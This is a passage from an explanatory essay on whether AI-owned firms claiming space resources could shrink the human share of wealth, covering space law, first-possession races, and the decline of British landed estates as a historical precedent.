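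Davidson calls such a lead permanent, which may be too strong. Even after everything in the solar system had been claimed, shares would go on changing because of the growth gap, and owners could still sell what they hold or spend the income while others reinvest. But no one could gain a share by claiming something new, at least within the solar system. Davidson thinks a party with more than 99.9% of the solar system's resources could plausibly go on to control resources beyond it. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that six hours of the Sun's output could launch probes toward every galaxy within reach, if each probe carried a 30-gram machine able to copy itself. With Freitas's 500-ton machines, the same launches could take up to 11,400 years of the Sun's output.

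### Where things stood in late 2026

The projects under way in 2026 were far smaller than this, though some companies already described them in the same terms. On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American regulator of radio and satellite communications, approved SpaceX's request to launch one million satellites as solar-powered data centres. In its application, quoted in CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites*, SpaceX called the project a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that can use its star's entire energy output.

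About 17,000 satellites were operating at the time, according to TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation*. The approval covers radio links, and SpaceX must still give the regulator more documents about debris before it can use some of the higher orbits. *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) reports that SpaceX must launch one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. SpaceX expects to start in 2028 at the earliest. Nine companies, five of them American, had announced plans for orbital data centres, but only SpaceX's plan had FCC approval. The Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) reports that Amazon, a rival, called the plan a "lofty ambition rather than a real plan".

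Space is attractive for its solar energy. A solar panel in a suitable orbit produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on Earth, because the orbiting panel is almost always in sunlight. In May 2026, Forethought estimated that launches cost about $1,500 per kilogram, then compared the cost of running one gigawatt of computing for five years in orbit and on the ground.

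| Where the computing runs | Starship reuse needed for that launch price | Five-year cost per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Earth, connected to the grid | None | $37.6 billion |
| Orbit, at $250 per kg | Booster flies about 10 times, upper stage once | $48.2 billion |
| Orbit, at $100 per kg | Both stages fly about 10 times | $35.0 billion |
| Orbit, at $50 per kg | Both stages fly about 25 times | $30.3 billion |

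The two cheaper orbital cases also assume lighter servers. Chips and other computing hardware cost $25.6 billion in every row, so even very cheap launches would reduce the total cost by only about a fifth. That saving might be enough to move much of the industry into orbit, but it is far too small to support a billionfold expansion.

On 14 November SpaceX caught Starship's upper stage at the launch pad for the first time, after 14 orbits. It lost the booster, which it had caught on three earlier flights. This was Starship's fifteenth full-scale flight and only its second trip to orbit, according to Business Standard's *SpaceX makes first launch pad catch of Starship after its orbital return* (2026). IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Starship Catch Brings First Upper-Stage Recovery* cautions that one catch does not demonstrate routine reuse, which also depends on inspection, repair and repeated launches.

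Engineers disagree about cooling. A vacuum carries no heat away, so a satellite has to radiate all of it. Ariel Ekblaw, who co-founded the company Rendezvous Robotics, compared orbital servers to "little volcanoes" in Axios' *How data centers in space could become a reality* (2026). Forethought is more optimistic, estimating that lightweight panels could radiate 170 to 360 watts per kilogram, compared with about 13 for the radiators on the International Space Station, and that cooling would make up only 2–5% of the total cost. Its estimates are forecasts based on materials tests, since no one has used such radiators at close to the necessary scale.

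Chip failures may add more to the cost of orbital data centres than cooling does. Technicians can replace failed chips on Earth but not in orbit, where each dead chip also wastes the power and cooling built for it. Forethought assumes that orbital centres lose 9% of their computing power each year, and that making up for it requires about 40% more launches and supporting hardware over five years. One commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of the study, *Will we really put data centers in space?*, thought these assumptions still favoured orbit, because chips could fail faster there and the satellites would need expensive propulsion and guidance systems. Slow links between satellites would probably also limit orbital centres to running AI models that have already been trained, at least at first.

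Assuming no transformative AI, Forethought expects orbital data centres to remain a small part of computing until 2030, but thinks they could make up much of the new computing capacity companies build in the following decade. In its slow scenario, SpaceX launches about 4 gigawatts of orbital data centres during 2031, while data centres on Earth might have added 100 gigawatts by 2030. Four gigawatts is about 0.02% of human energy use and one part in 10¹⁷ of the Sun's output.

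Work on resources from the Moon and asteroids was at an earlier stage. NASA hoped to land astronauts on the Moon as soon as 2028, for the first time since the Apollo programme, and planned a permanent base there. Japan's Hayabusa2 and NASA's OSIRIS-REx had brought samples back from asteroids for science. A few private companies had raised tens of millions of dollars to mine asteroids, far less than a single gigawatt of computing in orbit would cost.

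SpaceX's lead may matter more than the data centres in determining who gets space. Forethought judges Starship's closest competitors to be three to five years behind. While rockets carry up finished machines from Earth, that lead would be an ordinary business advantage. If self-reproducing industry arrived and doubled yearly, a lead of the same length could turn a 60% share into more than 90%. SpaceX's shares trade publicly, so its shareholders would own part of whatever it claimed.

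## Finding which rules decide who owns space resources

Respect for existing property does not determine what SpaceX or anyone else may claim in space, because an unmined asteroid has no owner for a rule against theft to protect. A separate rule has to assign ownership. That rule sets *a*, the fraction of new resources that humans get, in the allotment formula. In a large enough expansion, it could affect the human share of wealth more than everything people own today.

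### Owning the ground and owning what comes out of it

The basic law is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. According to IBTimes Australia's *Who Owns the Moon?*, more than 110 countries have ratified it, including all the major space powers. Article I of the treaty, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Outer Space Treaty*, makes space "free for exploration and use by all States" and guarantees free access to all areas of celestial bodies. Article II bars "national appropriation" by claim of sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means.

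Because Article II mentions only nations, a few people have argued that individuals may claim land. In 2000 Gregory Nemitz, an American, registered a claim to the asteroid Eros, and when a NASA probe landed there the next year he sent the agency a $20 parking bill. American courts rejected his claim. Most space lawyers would reject any such claim, because a private title has value only if a state will enforce it, and a state that enforced exclusive title to part of an asteroid would be indirectly appropriating it.

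The treaty has no article on who owns the water or metal that a company removes. Space mining is often compared to fishing on the high seas, where no state owns the ocean but a boat's owner keeps the catch. The United States took this approach in a 2015 act, which allows an American citizen who recovers a space resource to "possess, own, transport, use, and sell" it, subject to the country's international obligations. The act also disclaims sovereignty over any celestial body. Luxembourg's 2017 law declares that space resources can be owned, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed similar laws. Pavlova and Klyuchnikova, in *International Legal and National Aspects of Regulation of Space Resource Extraction Activities*, find that these laws secure ownership of extracted resources without formally challenging the ban on appropriation. Some governments still think the laws breach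 the ban, and the National Space Society's *NSS COPUOS 2025 Report* describes the question as still contested.

Suppose a crater holds 1,000 tonnes of ice and a company has mined 100. Under these laws it owns the 100 tonnes. It can't sell the crater, borrow against the other 900 tonnes or charge anyone rent, and a rival may start digging on the far side. If the laws gave it title to the ground, it would have owned all 1,000 tonnes from the day it made its claim.

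A rule that grants ownership only of extracted resources therefore slows down whoever arrives first, but it does not stop anyone from eventually taking everything. A company that fed an entire asteroid into its factories would own all of the asteroid's material, even though it never owned the asteroid itself. It would also own the factories, because under Article VIII being in space does not change who owns an object, even one built on a celestial body.

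### The Artemis Accords and the Moon Agreement

In 2020, the United States and seven other countries launched the Artemis Accords, a set of nonbinding principles for exploring the Moon. Signatories affirm that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. The Accords had 76 signatories in late September, nearly 40% of the world's countries (Dooren, 2026, *NASA Celebrates as Artemis Accords Surpasses 75 Signatories*). According to NASA, Vietnam became the 78th, at a ceremony that VietnamPlus' *US welcomes Vietnam’s accession to Artemis Accords on space exploration* (2026) dates to 28 October. Russia and China were not on the list in Tech Times' *Artemis Accords Update* (2026). The principles apply only to governments and only to civil activities (*Serbia, Mauritius Bring Artemis Accords to 70*, 2026), so they affect a company only through the state that licenses it.

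The Accords also provide for *safety zones*, areas around an operation where others should avoid interfering. A zone is supposed to end when the operation does, but a mine that ran for a century could keep its zone the whole time. If the mine stood on the best ice, its owner would have most of the benefits of owning the ground. IBTimes Australia reports that the United States and China both want permanent bases near the lunar south pole, so disputes over safety zones could arise long before anyone builds a self-reproducing factory.

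Article 11 of the 1979 Moon Agreement makes the Moon and its natural resources "the common heritage of mankind", and the agreement also covers the other bodies of the solar system. Its parties promise to set up an international regime once exploitation is about to become feasible, partly to share the benefits equitably. None of the major space powers joined, and seventeen parties remained after Saudi Arabia withdrew in 2024.

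The two camps overlap, since eleven of those seventeen also appear in Tech Times' list of Accords members. A state may be able to accept both the agreement and the Accords because the agreement's ban on property covers resources "in place". Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) argues from those words that whoever removes a resource may own it. The group campaigns for commercial settlement of space, and its reading leaves out the harder part of the agreement, the promise to share the benefits.

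### What the United Nations is negotiating

A working group of the UN's Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space has been trying to write principles that both camps could accept. UNOOSA's *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* sets out a five-year plan that ends in 2027, possibly with a General Assembly resolution. In *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities*, the group's chair and vice-chair, Freeland and Ahmed, separated the points on which members broadly agreed in July 2025 from those on which they did not.

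Members broadly agreed that mining must not amount to national appropriation, but not on whether it inherently does, which is the question that matters commercially. Safety zones were also in the disputed part, and benefit sharing appeared there only as a subject that states might take up later. Space Renaissance International reports that at a later meeting, in September 2025, members provisionally added language to the main text under which extraction would not count as appropriation.

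Two smaller passages of the draft would matter more in a very large expansion into space. One proposed definition of space resources excludes satellite orbits, radio frequencies and solar energy. If states adopt it, the principles will not cover sunlight, so it would go to whoever put up a collector. Neighbours in the collector's shadow could appeal only to general duties such as consultation. The other passage, from the disputed part of the draft, would have states avoid the "destruction of a celestial body" that contains resources. Taken literally, this would forbid dismantling Mercury or consuming an entire asteroid.

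Neither passage would bind anyone, because the principles are meant to be recommendations. They also need consensus, so a single member can block them. In April 2026, Freeland said that a consolidated draft would be ready by early September and that up to six more meetings would follow, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*. Ünüvar (2026), in *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS*, says the first of these meetings is on 24 September. Agreement by 2027 is possible but looks hard. The Secure World Foundation reports that at the full committee's 2026 session, China and several other delegations held out for explicit references to developing countries, and none of the compromise wordings won consensus.

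### Claims by AI-run firms

The Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for national space activities "whether carried out by governmental or non-governmental entities", according to a summary by UNOOSA, the UN's office for outer space affairs. Article VI requires the "appropriate" state to authorise private activities and supervise them continuously. The treaty does not define which state is appropriate, but in practice it is usually the one where the company is based or from which it launches.

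An AI cannot get a licence in its own name, but a company that it runs can. The American act of 2015 counts any company organised under American law as a citizen, regardless of who owns it or whether a person or an AI makes its decisions. Luxembourg requires more of applicants, which must name every shareholder with at least 10% and have at least two managers of good repute and suitable experience, but those managers could still approve whatever an AI recommended.

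Authorisation does not by itself give humans a stake in anything, but a government could make human ownership a condition of it. If a state licensed only companies in which people held at least 80% of the shares, those companies' claims would start out at least 80% human-owned.

The weakness of this idea is that a firm needs only one state willing to license it. Shipowners already choose where to register their ships, and Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of the world's merchant tonnage. If one small country licensed AI-owned mining firms for an annual fee, that fee might be all that humans received from the mining.

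Governments would also lose some control over industry in space as it grew. A regulator can stop a rocket before launch or block a shipment of chips, but would find it harder to stop a factory that other factories had built from asteroid rock. The draft principles defer the registration of "human-made objects" constructed in space from space resources, and it is debatable whether a machine built by other machines counts as human-made.

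### First-come filing for orbits

States already divide up scarce radio frequencies and orbital positions for satellites without anyone owning them. An operator needs frequencies free of interference and, in some cases, a particular position, so its government files a plan with the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. The filing gives priority over later applicants, who must coordinate with earlier ones and avoid interfering with them. It lapses if nobody uses the frequencies or position.

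Filing for an orbit costs little compared with building a satellite, so governments have claimed far more orbits than they could use. Around 1990 Tonga, with roughly 100,000 people, filed for sixteen positions in geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above one point on the equator. It planned to lease them to foreign companies and kept six after other operators objected. In 2021 Rwanda filed for more than 300,000 satellites on behalf of a private venture.

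The union responded by requiring operators to start using their frequencies within seven years of filing. Since 2019, large constellations have also had to launch a tenth of their satellites within two years after that deadline, half within five and all within seven. SpaceX's schedule for its million satellites follows the same steps. These deadlines prevent hoarding but favour the operators that can launch fastest.

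In 1988 the union's members made an exception that matters for the human share. They set aside certain frequencies and reserved a geostationary position for every country, including those with no satellites. Many countries have never used their positions, but early filers could not take them. The members managed this partly because they acted before those frequencies were crowded.

### Common heritage on the deep seabed

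The rules for the seabed beyond national waters are the closest thing to a working version of the Moon Agreement. Under the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea, the seabed's minerals are the common heritage of mankind, and the International Seabed Authority grants contracts to explore and mine them. A company needs a member state to sponsor it, much as a space company needs a state's authorisation.

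The convention also has a rule for dividing claims. An applicant proposes an area big enough for two mines and splits it into halves of equal estimated value. The Authority then chooses which half to reserve for itself or for developing countries. The applicant knows far more about the minerals than the Authority does, but it cannot profit from an uneven split because it doesn't choose which half it gets.

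The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, obtained exploration rights in areas reserved for poorer countries through subsidiaries that Nauru and Tonga sponsor. Nauru and Tonga can collect payments, but most of any profit would go to the company's shareholders. Poorer countries can therefore receive much less than half of the value even when a rule reserves half of all sites for them.

The United States never joined the convention and has had its own seabed mining law since 1980. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under that law, and The Metals Company applied within days. The Authority's secretary-general and China both objected that no country may authorise mining of the international seabed on its own. In July the Authority's members ended their session without agreeing on a mining code, which had been in the works for more than a decade. They also ordered an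 inquiry into whether contractors were meeting their obligations. In January 2026 American regulators began letting companies apply for exploration and commercial mining in a single step.

A common-heritage rule binds only the states that accept it, and a powerful state that stays out can issue its own permits. No major power is a party to the Moon Agreement, so a shared regime in space would have to offer the major powers something better than they could take by themselves.

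### What a race does to the prize

First possession is cheap to administer because nobody has to hold an auction or track down everyone with a right to a share. It also gives the resource to someone who is ready to use it. But it rewards those who can act early, so people spend money to do so.

Terry Anderson and Peter Hill described this in *The Race for Property Rights* (1990), using the settlement of the American West as an example. The government gave land to people who arrived first and farmed it for several years. Settlers moved in before farming there was profitable so that others wouldn't claim the land first, and they lost much of the free land's value through years of poverty. In *The Rule of First Possession and the Design of the Law* (1995), Dean Lueck worked out when such losses occur.

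A simple example shows the size of the problem. Suppose claiming a site costs 100 no matter when it is done, the site's income grows at 3% a year, and investors require a 5% return. The best time to claim is when the income reaches 5 a year, because the 100 would earn that much if invested elsewhere. At that point the site is worth 250, so the claimant gains 150.

With several equal claimants, nobody can wait that long. Each has a reason to claim the site slightly before the others, so someone claims it as soon as it is worth the 100 it costs. That happens when the income is 2 a year, about 31 years too early. The race to claim the site eliminates the entire gain of 150, which was worth about 33 at that date.

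The result changes if one claimant has much lower costs than the rest. If the leader can claim the site for 60 while everyone else needs 100, it only has to move just before the others would. It gets a site worth 100 and gains 40, compared with the 46 it could have gained with no rivals. A race wastes the least when one party has a large advantage, but that party then gets nearly everything.

U is only the value left after the costs of claiming, so a race between equally matched claimants pushes U toward zero and barely changes anyone's share, though humans would lose a gain they might have had. First possession threatens the human share when non-human claimants have a substantial lead.

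Lueck separates claims to a whole deposit from claims to whatever someone has already taken out of it. The second kind leads to waste because people hurry to extract. In early Texas oil fields, neighbours drilled into the same underground pool, and each owned what came up their own well. They drilled far too many wells and lost pressure, which left oil in the ground. The present approach in space gives companies full title to what they extract but no title to the ground, which encourages the same behaviour wherever several companies share a deposit.

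### Colonists selected for speed

Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) models an extreme case of the race, in which colonists spread between the stars. Colonists arrive at a star system, use its resources to grow, and then launch "seeds" toward other systems. They choose how long to stay, how many seeds to send and how fast the seeds travel.

Colonists might begin with different aims, but those who stay to enjoy a system, or save part of it for later, reach the next one after someone else has taken it. After many steps, the colonists at the frontier are mostly descendants of those who turned everything they found into more and faster seeds. Hanson can therefore predict how they behave without knowing what the first colonists wanted. Each wave burns through resources that could have supported far more if anyone had been able to protect them, which is what the title refers to.

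Hanson's model applies only if there are many rivals and no authority can hold them to an agreement. Such an authority is conceivable within the solar system, since a radio signal takes only about four hours to reach Neptune. But the nearest star is more than four light years away, so a court on Earth would learn of a violation there years after it happened. Hanson's argument is therefore much stronger beyond the solar system. If it is right, the resources there would eventually belong to whoever spent the least on anything except expansion, and probably few of those owners would be human.

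### Four rules compared

The table compares first possession with three alternatives. In all four, humans start with 90% of all wealth, and the new resources are worth about 26 times existing wealth, as in the middle case for energy from space. The fractions are shares of the sites' value after development costs. In the auction and under equal shares, developers pay 80% of a site's value to whoever holds the rights.

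| Rule | Human fraction of new claims if human-owned firms develop 90% of sites | Human fraction if AI-owned firms develop them all | Human share of all wealth in that second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| First possession | 90% | 0% | 3.4% |
| Auction, with proceeds going to humans | 98% | 80% | 80% |
| Equal shares for every person, none sold | 98% | 80% | 80% |
| Equal shares, half sold early and cheaply to AI-owned funds | 58% | 40% | 42% |
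| Common heritage, royalty of 10% of site value | 91% | 10% | 13% |

If human-owned firms did most of the developing, humans would do well under nearly any of these rules. The choice of rule matters when they don't, and how well humans do then depends on how much of a site's value the developer has to hand over.

First possession has the advantage of needing no world agreement, and developers keep the full reward for being first. Its moral defence usually goes back to John Locke, who held that a person who mixes labour with something unowned owns it, provided "enough, and as good" is left for others. Taken strictly, this condition would fail as the last asteroids were claimed, since a latecomer would find nothing as good. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), read it more loosely. He allowed an appropriation if it leaves nobody worse off than if the thing had stayed open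 to all, and he let owners compensate anyone it does harm. An AI-owned firm that took most of the solar system could probably meet his version, because people on Earth weren't using those resources and might get cheaper goods. His condition limits harm but not how small a share can become. Nozick also asked whether an astronaut who clears a plot on Mars would own the plot or the whole planet, which is unclear under the theory.

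An auction avoids the race because the right goes to the highest bidder instead of the first to arrive. The United States has auctioned radio spectrum since 1994 and raised more than $200 billion. Humans could collect most of the value even if AI-owned firms won every site, as long as several bidders competed. With one dominant bidder, the price could be close to nothing. In the middle case, AI-owned firms with a tenth of existing wealth could pay at most 0.4% of what the resources would be worth, so the seller would have to release sites slowly or accept a share of future income instead of cash. The seller would also need a right to sell, and under Article II no state can sell the ground.

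Equal shares issued in advance would give every living person the same stake in everything still unclaimed, and developers would lease sites from the shareholders. Of the four rules, only this one directly supports the typical person's share. It resembles the reservation of orbital positions for countries in 1988, but with shares going to people instead. People might sell their shares before they are worth much. Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies in 1992, and many people sold theirs for a few dollars. A ban on selling or a public fund that held the shares on people's behalf would prevent that, but either would leave people unable to raise money from their stake when they needed it. The scheme's designers would also have to decide what to give people born later.

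Royalties under a common-heritage rule are easier for developers to accept because developers pay them only when they produce something. But the share of a site's value that a royalty on sales takes can vary widely with the project's costs. The solar collector described earlier sells power worth 100 and costs 90, so a royalty of 5% on sales takes half of the 10 that the site is worth, and a royalty above 10% would stop the project. If the cost later falls to 40, the same 5% takes only a twelfth of the site's value. A rate low enough for the first projects would therefore leave humans with very little once technology improved, unless the regime could raise the rate. A royalty on profits would avoid this, but companies can disguise profits more easily than sales. Most royalty proposals for seabed mining have been below 10% of the metal's value.

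The three alternatives also require the likely winners of a race to give something up. They have the most reason to agree while nobody knows who would win, because each would then be exchanging an uncertain chance for a guaranteed share. A firm or country that already led by several doublings would be giving up resources it could otherwise expect to take.

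## Testing the method on British landed estates

British landowners lost most of their share of national wealth between about 1750 and 1914, although almost none lost their titles. Other people built factories, railways and docks, and farmers overseas ploughed up land that competed with British estates. All the owners were human, so the human share stayed at 100%. The case can therefore test only the arithmetic of dilution, with landowners as the old owners and everyone else as the new ones.

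### From over half of wealth to a twentieth

*Capital is Back* (Piketty and Zucman, 2013) estimates British wealth back to 1700. Total wealth stayed at roughly 6.5 to 7 years of national income throughout the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, but its composition changed. Farmland was worth four to five years of income around 1700. *The Metamorphoses of Capital*, Toche's lecture notes on Piketty's later book, reports that by 1914 British assets abroad were worth two years of income and six times as much as farmland at home. Farmland was therefore worth about a third of a year's income.

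| Year | Farmland, in years of national income | Farmland's share of national wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 1700 | About 4 | 57% |
| 1914 | About 0.33 | 5% |
| 2010 | Less than 0.1 | Less than 2% |

The early figures are rough. The values for the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries are isolated estimates rather than yearly series (Piketty 2014, *Technical appendix of the book « Capital in the twenty-first century»*). But writers using independent methods got estimates of similar size, and the fall is so large that it would still show even if the early figures were far off.

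In the odds formula, the odds of farmland to other wealth fell from 4:3 in 1700 to 1:20 in 1914. They shrank by a factor of about 27 in 214 years, which gives a growth gap of 1.5 percentage points a year. If farmland was worth five of the seven years of income in 1700, rather than four, the gap was 1.8 points. If the whole fall from 4:3 came after 1750, the gap was 2.0 points.

Farmland also behaved much like a fixed endowment. By the usual estimates, real national income was about twenty times larger in 1914 than in 1700. If farmland's real value had not risen at all over that period, the formula for a fixed endowment would have put its share in 1914 at just under 3%. Its actual share was 5%, so its real value had risen by about two thirds.

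These figures measure farmland rather than the wealth of the aristocracy. Small farmers, the Church and colleges owned some of the farmland, and many aristocrats owned other things. Counts of individual fortunes would be better evidence, but the available records leave out land. The historian William Rubinstein used probate records, which list the personal assets people left when they died. According to the London Review of Books' *Golden Dolly*, he found 881 people who died between 1809 and 1839 leaving at least £100,000 in personal assets, nine of them millionaires. Because land didn't count as a personal asset, a duke with a vast estate might not appear at all.

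Rubinstein's wider study also drew on income tax and other records, and included the great landowners. RightsDesk's *Men of Property*, a publisher's summary of the study, reports that the largest group of rich Victorians made their money in commerce and finance, especially in the City of London, so new wealth did not come only from factories. Lindert (1986) quotes the Victorian statistician Robert Giffen, who thought that between 1830 and 1880 the rich had become "more numerous, but not richer individually". That would fit dilution by newcomers, though Lindert notes that Giffen had only a few miscellaneous statistics.

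### Growth elsewhere, then cheap grain

For most of the period, farmland lost ground simply because other wealth grew faster. After the 1870s its own value fell as well.

Britain had removed its main tariffs on foreign grain in 1846, but high transport costs protected British farmers from the full effect until railways across the American prairies and cheap steamships lowered those costs a generation later. Wheat sold for more than 55 shillings a quarter (eight bushels) in the early 1870s and about 23 shillings in 1894. Rents fell by roughly a quarter on average, and by much more in the wheat counties of the south and east. Dairy and livestock farms suffered less, partly because cheap grain lowered the cost of feed.

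British estates earned less after American settlers brought new land into use, even though nobody took land from the owners, because land was no longer as scarce. Resources from space could reduce the income from land on Earth in the same way.

Newly opened land can even reduce the value of all land relative to income. Piketty and Zucman found that farmland in the United States was worth only one to two years of national income around 1800, compared with three to four in Europe, although America had far more land per person. Land was so plentiful that its low price outweighed its quantity. They explain this with a model in which land and labour cannot easily replace each other, so extra acres add little once there are too few people to work them.

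A rough calculation can separate the growth of other wealth from the slump in land. Suppose that between 1870 and 1910 rents fell by a quarter and the price of an estate fell from 30 years' rent to 20. Land would then have lost half its value. According to Piketty and Zucman, Britain's total wealth grew by 2.1% a year in real terms over those forty years, or 2.3-fold overall. Farmland made up 5% of wealth in 1910, so these figures imply that it made up about 22% in 1870.

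| Period | Farmland's share at start | Farmland's share at end | Growth gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1870 | 57% | 22% | 0.9 points |
| 1870–1910 | 22% | 5% | 4.3 points |

On these assumptions, two thirds of the fall in land's share of wealth, measured in percentage points, came before the grain slump. During the slump, other wealth grew by about 2.6% a year and land lost about 1.7% a year, so growth in other wealth accounted for more of the gap between the two rates than cheap grain did. If land's value hadn't fallen at all, its share would have dropped to about 9% instead of 5%. If land lost only a third of its value, its share in 1870 was nearer 17%, and the gap in growth rates during the slump was about 3.4 points a year.

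Other British investors gained from the same change. Some of the money that built American railways came from London, and by 1914 Britain's foreign assets of all kinds earned about 5% a year. Someone who owned both a Norfolk wheat farm and shares in an American railway had some protection, because the railway profited from carrying the grain that undercut the farm.

### Spending and debt

Landowners could have kept their share of total wealth without any talent for industry. From 1700 to 1914, total wealth grew by about 1.4% a year and the value of farmland by about 0.2%. To keep its share, a family whose wealth was all in land had to save about 1.2% of the land's value each year and invest it in other assets. Rent was typically 3 or 4% of the land's value, so the family had to save about a third of its rent, before any interest on debts.

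Many landowners did invest, but they put the money back into their land. Piketty and Zucman cite estimates that drainage, irrigation and other improvements could take 3–4% of national income a year in traditional societies. When land was worth four years of national income, that was nearly 1% of its value, not far below the amount the family would have needed to save. The spending kept the land productive but left the money in an asset that was falling behind.

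After 1870, saving was no longer enough to preserve a landed family's share of total wealth. Land lost 1.7% of its value a year while total wealth grew by 2.1%, so a family that owned only land would have had to save 3.8% of the land's value each year, more than the whole rent. It could preserve its share only by selling land early and buying assets with higher returns.

Law and custom made that difficult. Great families usually tied up their estates in a *strict settlement*, under which each heir held the land for life and could not freely sell it. The heir also had to pay an income to his father's widow and lump sums to his younger brothers and sisters, often out of borrowed money. In 1882, when prices were already falling, Parliament gave these heirs a general power to sell.

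Debt made the slump worse. If an estate brought in £4,000 a year in rent and owed £2,000 in interest, a 25% fall in rent cut the family's income after interest by half. Some families had ruined themselves long before cheap grain arrived. The second Duke of Buckingham owed more than £1 million when the contents of his house at Stowe were auctioned in 1848.

### How much taxes explain

Heavy taxation came too late to explain the decline. The estate duty of 1894 charged between 1% and 8% of what a person left, and the top rate applied only above £1 million. If an estate passed to an heir every thirty years, an 8% duty reduced its growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year. The 15% top rate that applied from 1909 reduced it by about 0.5 points, and the 40% rate of 1919 by about 1.7.

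By 1914, before death duties reached their heaviest rates, farmland had already lost more than nine tenths of its original share of wealth. The duties also fell on business fortunes, so they did little to make landowners poorer relative to other rich families. Before 1894, the law had taxed inherited land more lightly than other inheritances.

Taxes could still have mattered indirectly. Selling fields to pay a duty reduced a family's wealth but not the amount of farmland in the country, so the sale would not show up in the farmland figures. Fear of future taxes may also have lowered what buyers would pay for land, particularly after the government proposed new land taxes in 1909. Neither effect could account for the long decline before 1870.

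### Beren's parallel and its critics

Beren cites the decline of the landed aristocracy as the precedent for the dilution of human wealth. Landowners seemed very well placed to profit from industrialisation because they owned most of the capital and controlled politics at a time when canals, factories and railways needed huge investments.

He thinks the landowners lost their position because they could no longer collect most of the value that other people created. A farm's yield was predictable and there were many possible tenants, so a landlord could set the rent to take nearly everything above the tenant's living costs. A factory owner needed far less land for each pound of output and could choose between competing landlords, who knew less than he did about what a site was worth. The factory owner therefore kept the value above the market rent.

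This account of how industrialists got started is plausible, but the wealth figures fit a simpler explanation about as well, that landowners spent most of their rents and reinvested much of the rest in land. The difference matters for AI because people could avoid the landowners' mistake by saving more and holding different assets, but a persistent leak would continue however carefully they invested.

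One of Beren's readers objected that the heirs of the European nobility are still very rich on average. Another replied that the first was considering only the survivors. Britain had 322 English and Scottish peers in 1707, while eighteenth-century Europe had perhaps three or four million nobles, most of whose descendants do not live on rents today. A third reader asked for figures on what happened to the typical aristocrat, but no one in the discussion gave any.

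Heirs can be richer than their ancestors and still own a smaller share of the country's wealth. An estate that made up one part in 10,000 of British wealth in 1700 and kept pace with other farmland would have been worth about two thirds more in real terms by 1914. But it would have made up only one part in 120,000 of the total, a twelfth of its former share.

Readers also pointed out that revolution, conquest and land reform destroyed many aristocracies, as in France and China. Those cases are poor evidence for dilution, and Beren acknowledges that the process was violent in many countries. Britain is useful because its landowners declined without any of these. The United Kingdom figures include Ireland, where tenants fought a long campaign against their landlords and the state later lent them money to buy the land. But Irish landlords were paid, and Ireland was too small a part of the total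 to explain a twelvefold fall.

### Owners who moved into the new economy

Some landowners did very well. The Grosvenors, later Dukes of Westminster, owned fields that became Mayfair and Belgravia. They leased out plots, the leaseholders paid for the houses, and the family got the houses when the leases ended. Property law gave an old owner new capital that other people had paid for. Owners of coal-bearing land also profited, because English law generally gave them the minerals underneath and they could charge a royalty on every ton. The Marquesses of Bute earned royalties from Welsh coal and built docks at Cardiff to ship it.

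Active investment was riskier. The seventh Duke of Devonshire invested a fortune in the steelworks, docks and shipyard at Barrow-in-Furness, and much of it earned little after the boom of the early 1870s ended. His family stayed rich, but he would have done better with a wider spread of investments. For much of the period, diversifying was hard. Until the 1850s, most manufacturing firms were partnerships that sold no shares to outsiders, so a landowner who wanted to own part of the cotton industry had to find a mill owner willing to take him as a partner. Landowners could always buy government bonds and canal shares, and later railway shares.

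These are famous families, and we can learn little from them about the average return to a diversified landowner. There is better evidence on how much industrial money went into land. Nicholas (2003), in *Businessmen and land ownership in the late nineteenth century*, studied 295 businessmen and found that few owned large amounts of land, and that those who did kept only a small part of their wealth in it. Land purchases therefore did not return much industrial money to the old owners.

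### From landowners to humans

The British case supports using the growth gap to predict what happens to owners who keep an old asset and spend its income. It is weaker evidence of how large the gap would be with AI, because the circumstances differ in several ways, not all of them bad for people.

The most obvious difference is speed. The value of farmland grew about a seventh as fast as other wealth. If human wealth lagged by the same proportion while all other wealth grew at a continuous rate of 30% a year, the gap in growth rates would be about 26 percentage points, and a fall from 57% to 5% of total wealth would take 13 years instead of the 214 it took for farmland. Landed families had several generations to notice the problem, change the law and retrain their heirs.

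Those heirs could also compete on equal terms. A landowner's son could become as capable a banker or engineer as any other, and his rivals also grew old, divided their fortunes among children and spent money on houses. People could not compete equally with far more capable AIs, except through loyal AIs of their own. One of Beren's readers argued that the aristocrats would have kept their share of wealth if an equal share of industrialists and workers had been dedicated to enriching them.

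But people would start from a much better position than the landowners did. In 1700 the landed families owned the old economy and almost none of what would replace it. Humans today own the chip factories, the data centres and the companies that develop AI. Someone with shares in those companies is more like a landowner with coal under his fields, while someone whose only asset is a house far from any useful resource is more like the owner of a wheat farm in 1870.

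## Judging whether a very small share would harm people

An English estate's share of national wealth could fall by eleven twelfths between 1700 and 1914 even as the estate rose in value. Humans might gain much more, even with a much smaller share. If they held 0.001% of an economy a million times larger than today's, they would own ten times all the wealth that exists now.

### Who expects a small share to be enough

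Several writers find this kind of arithmetic reassuring, though under different conditions. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that even a small amount of capital owned before full automation could become a fortune after it. This would happen only if people kept owning the capital and the population grew more slowly than its wealth.

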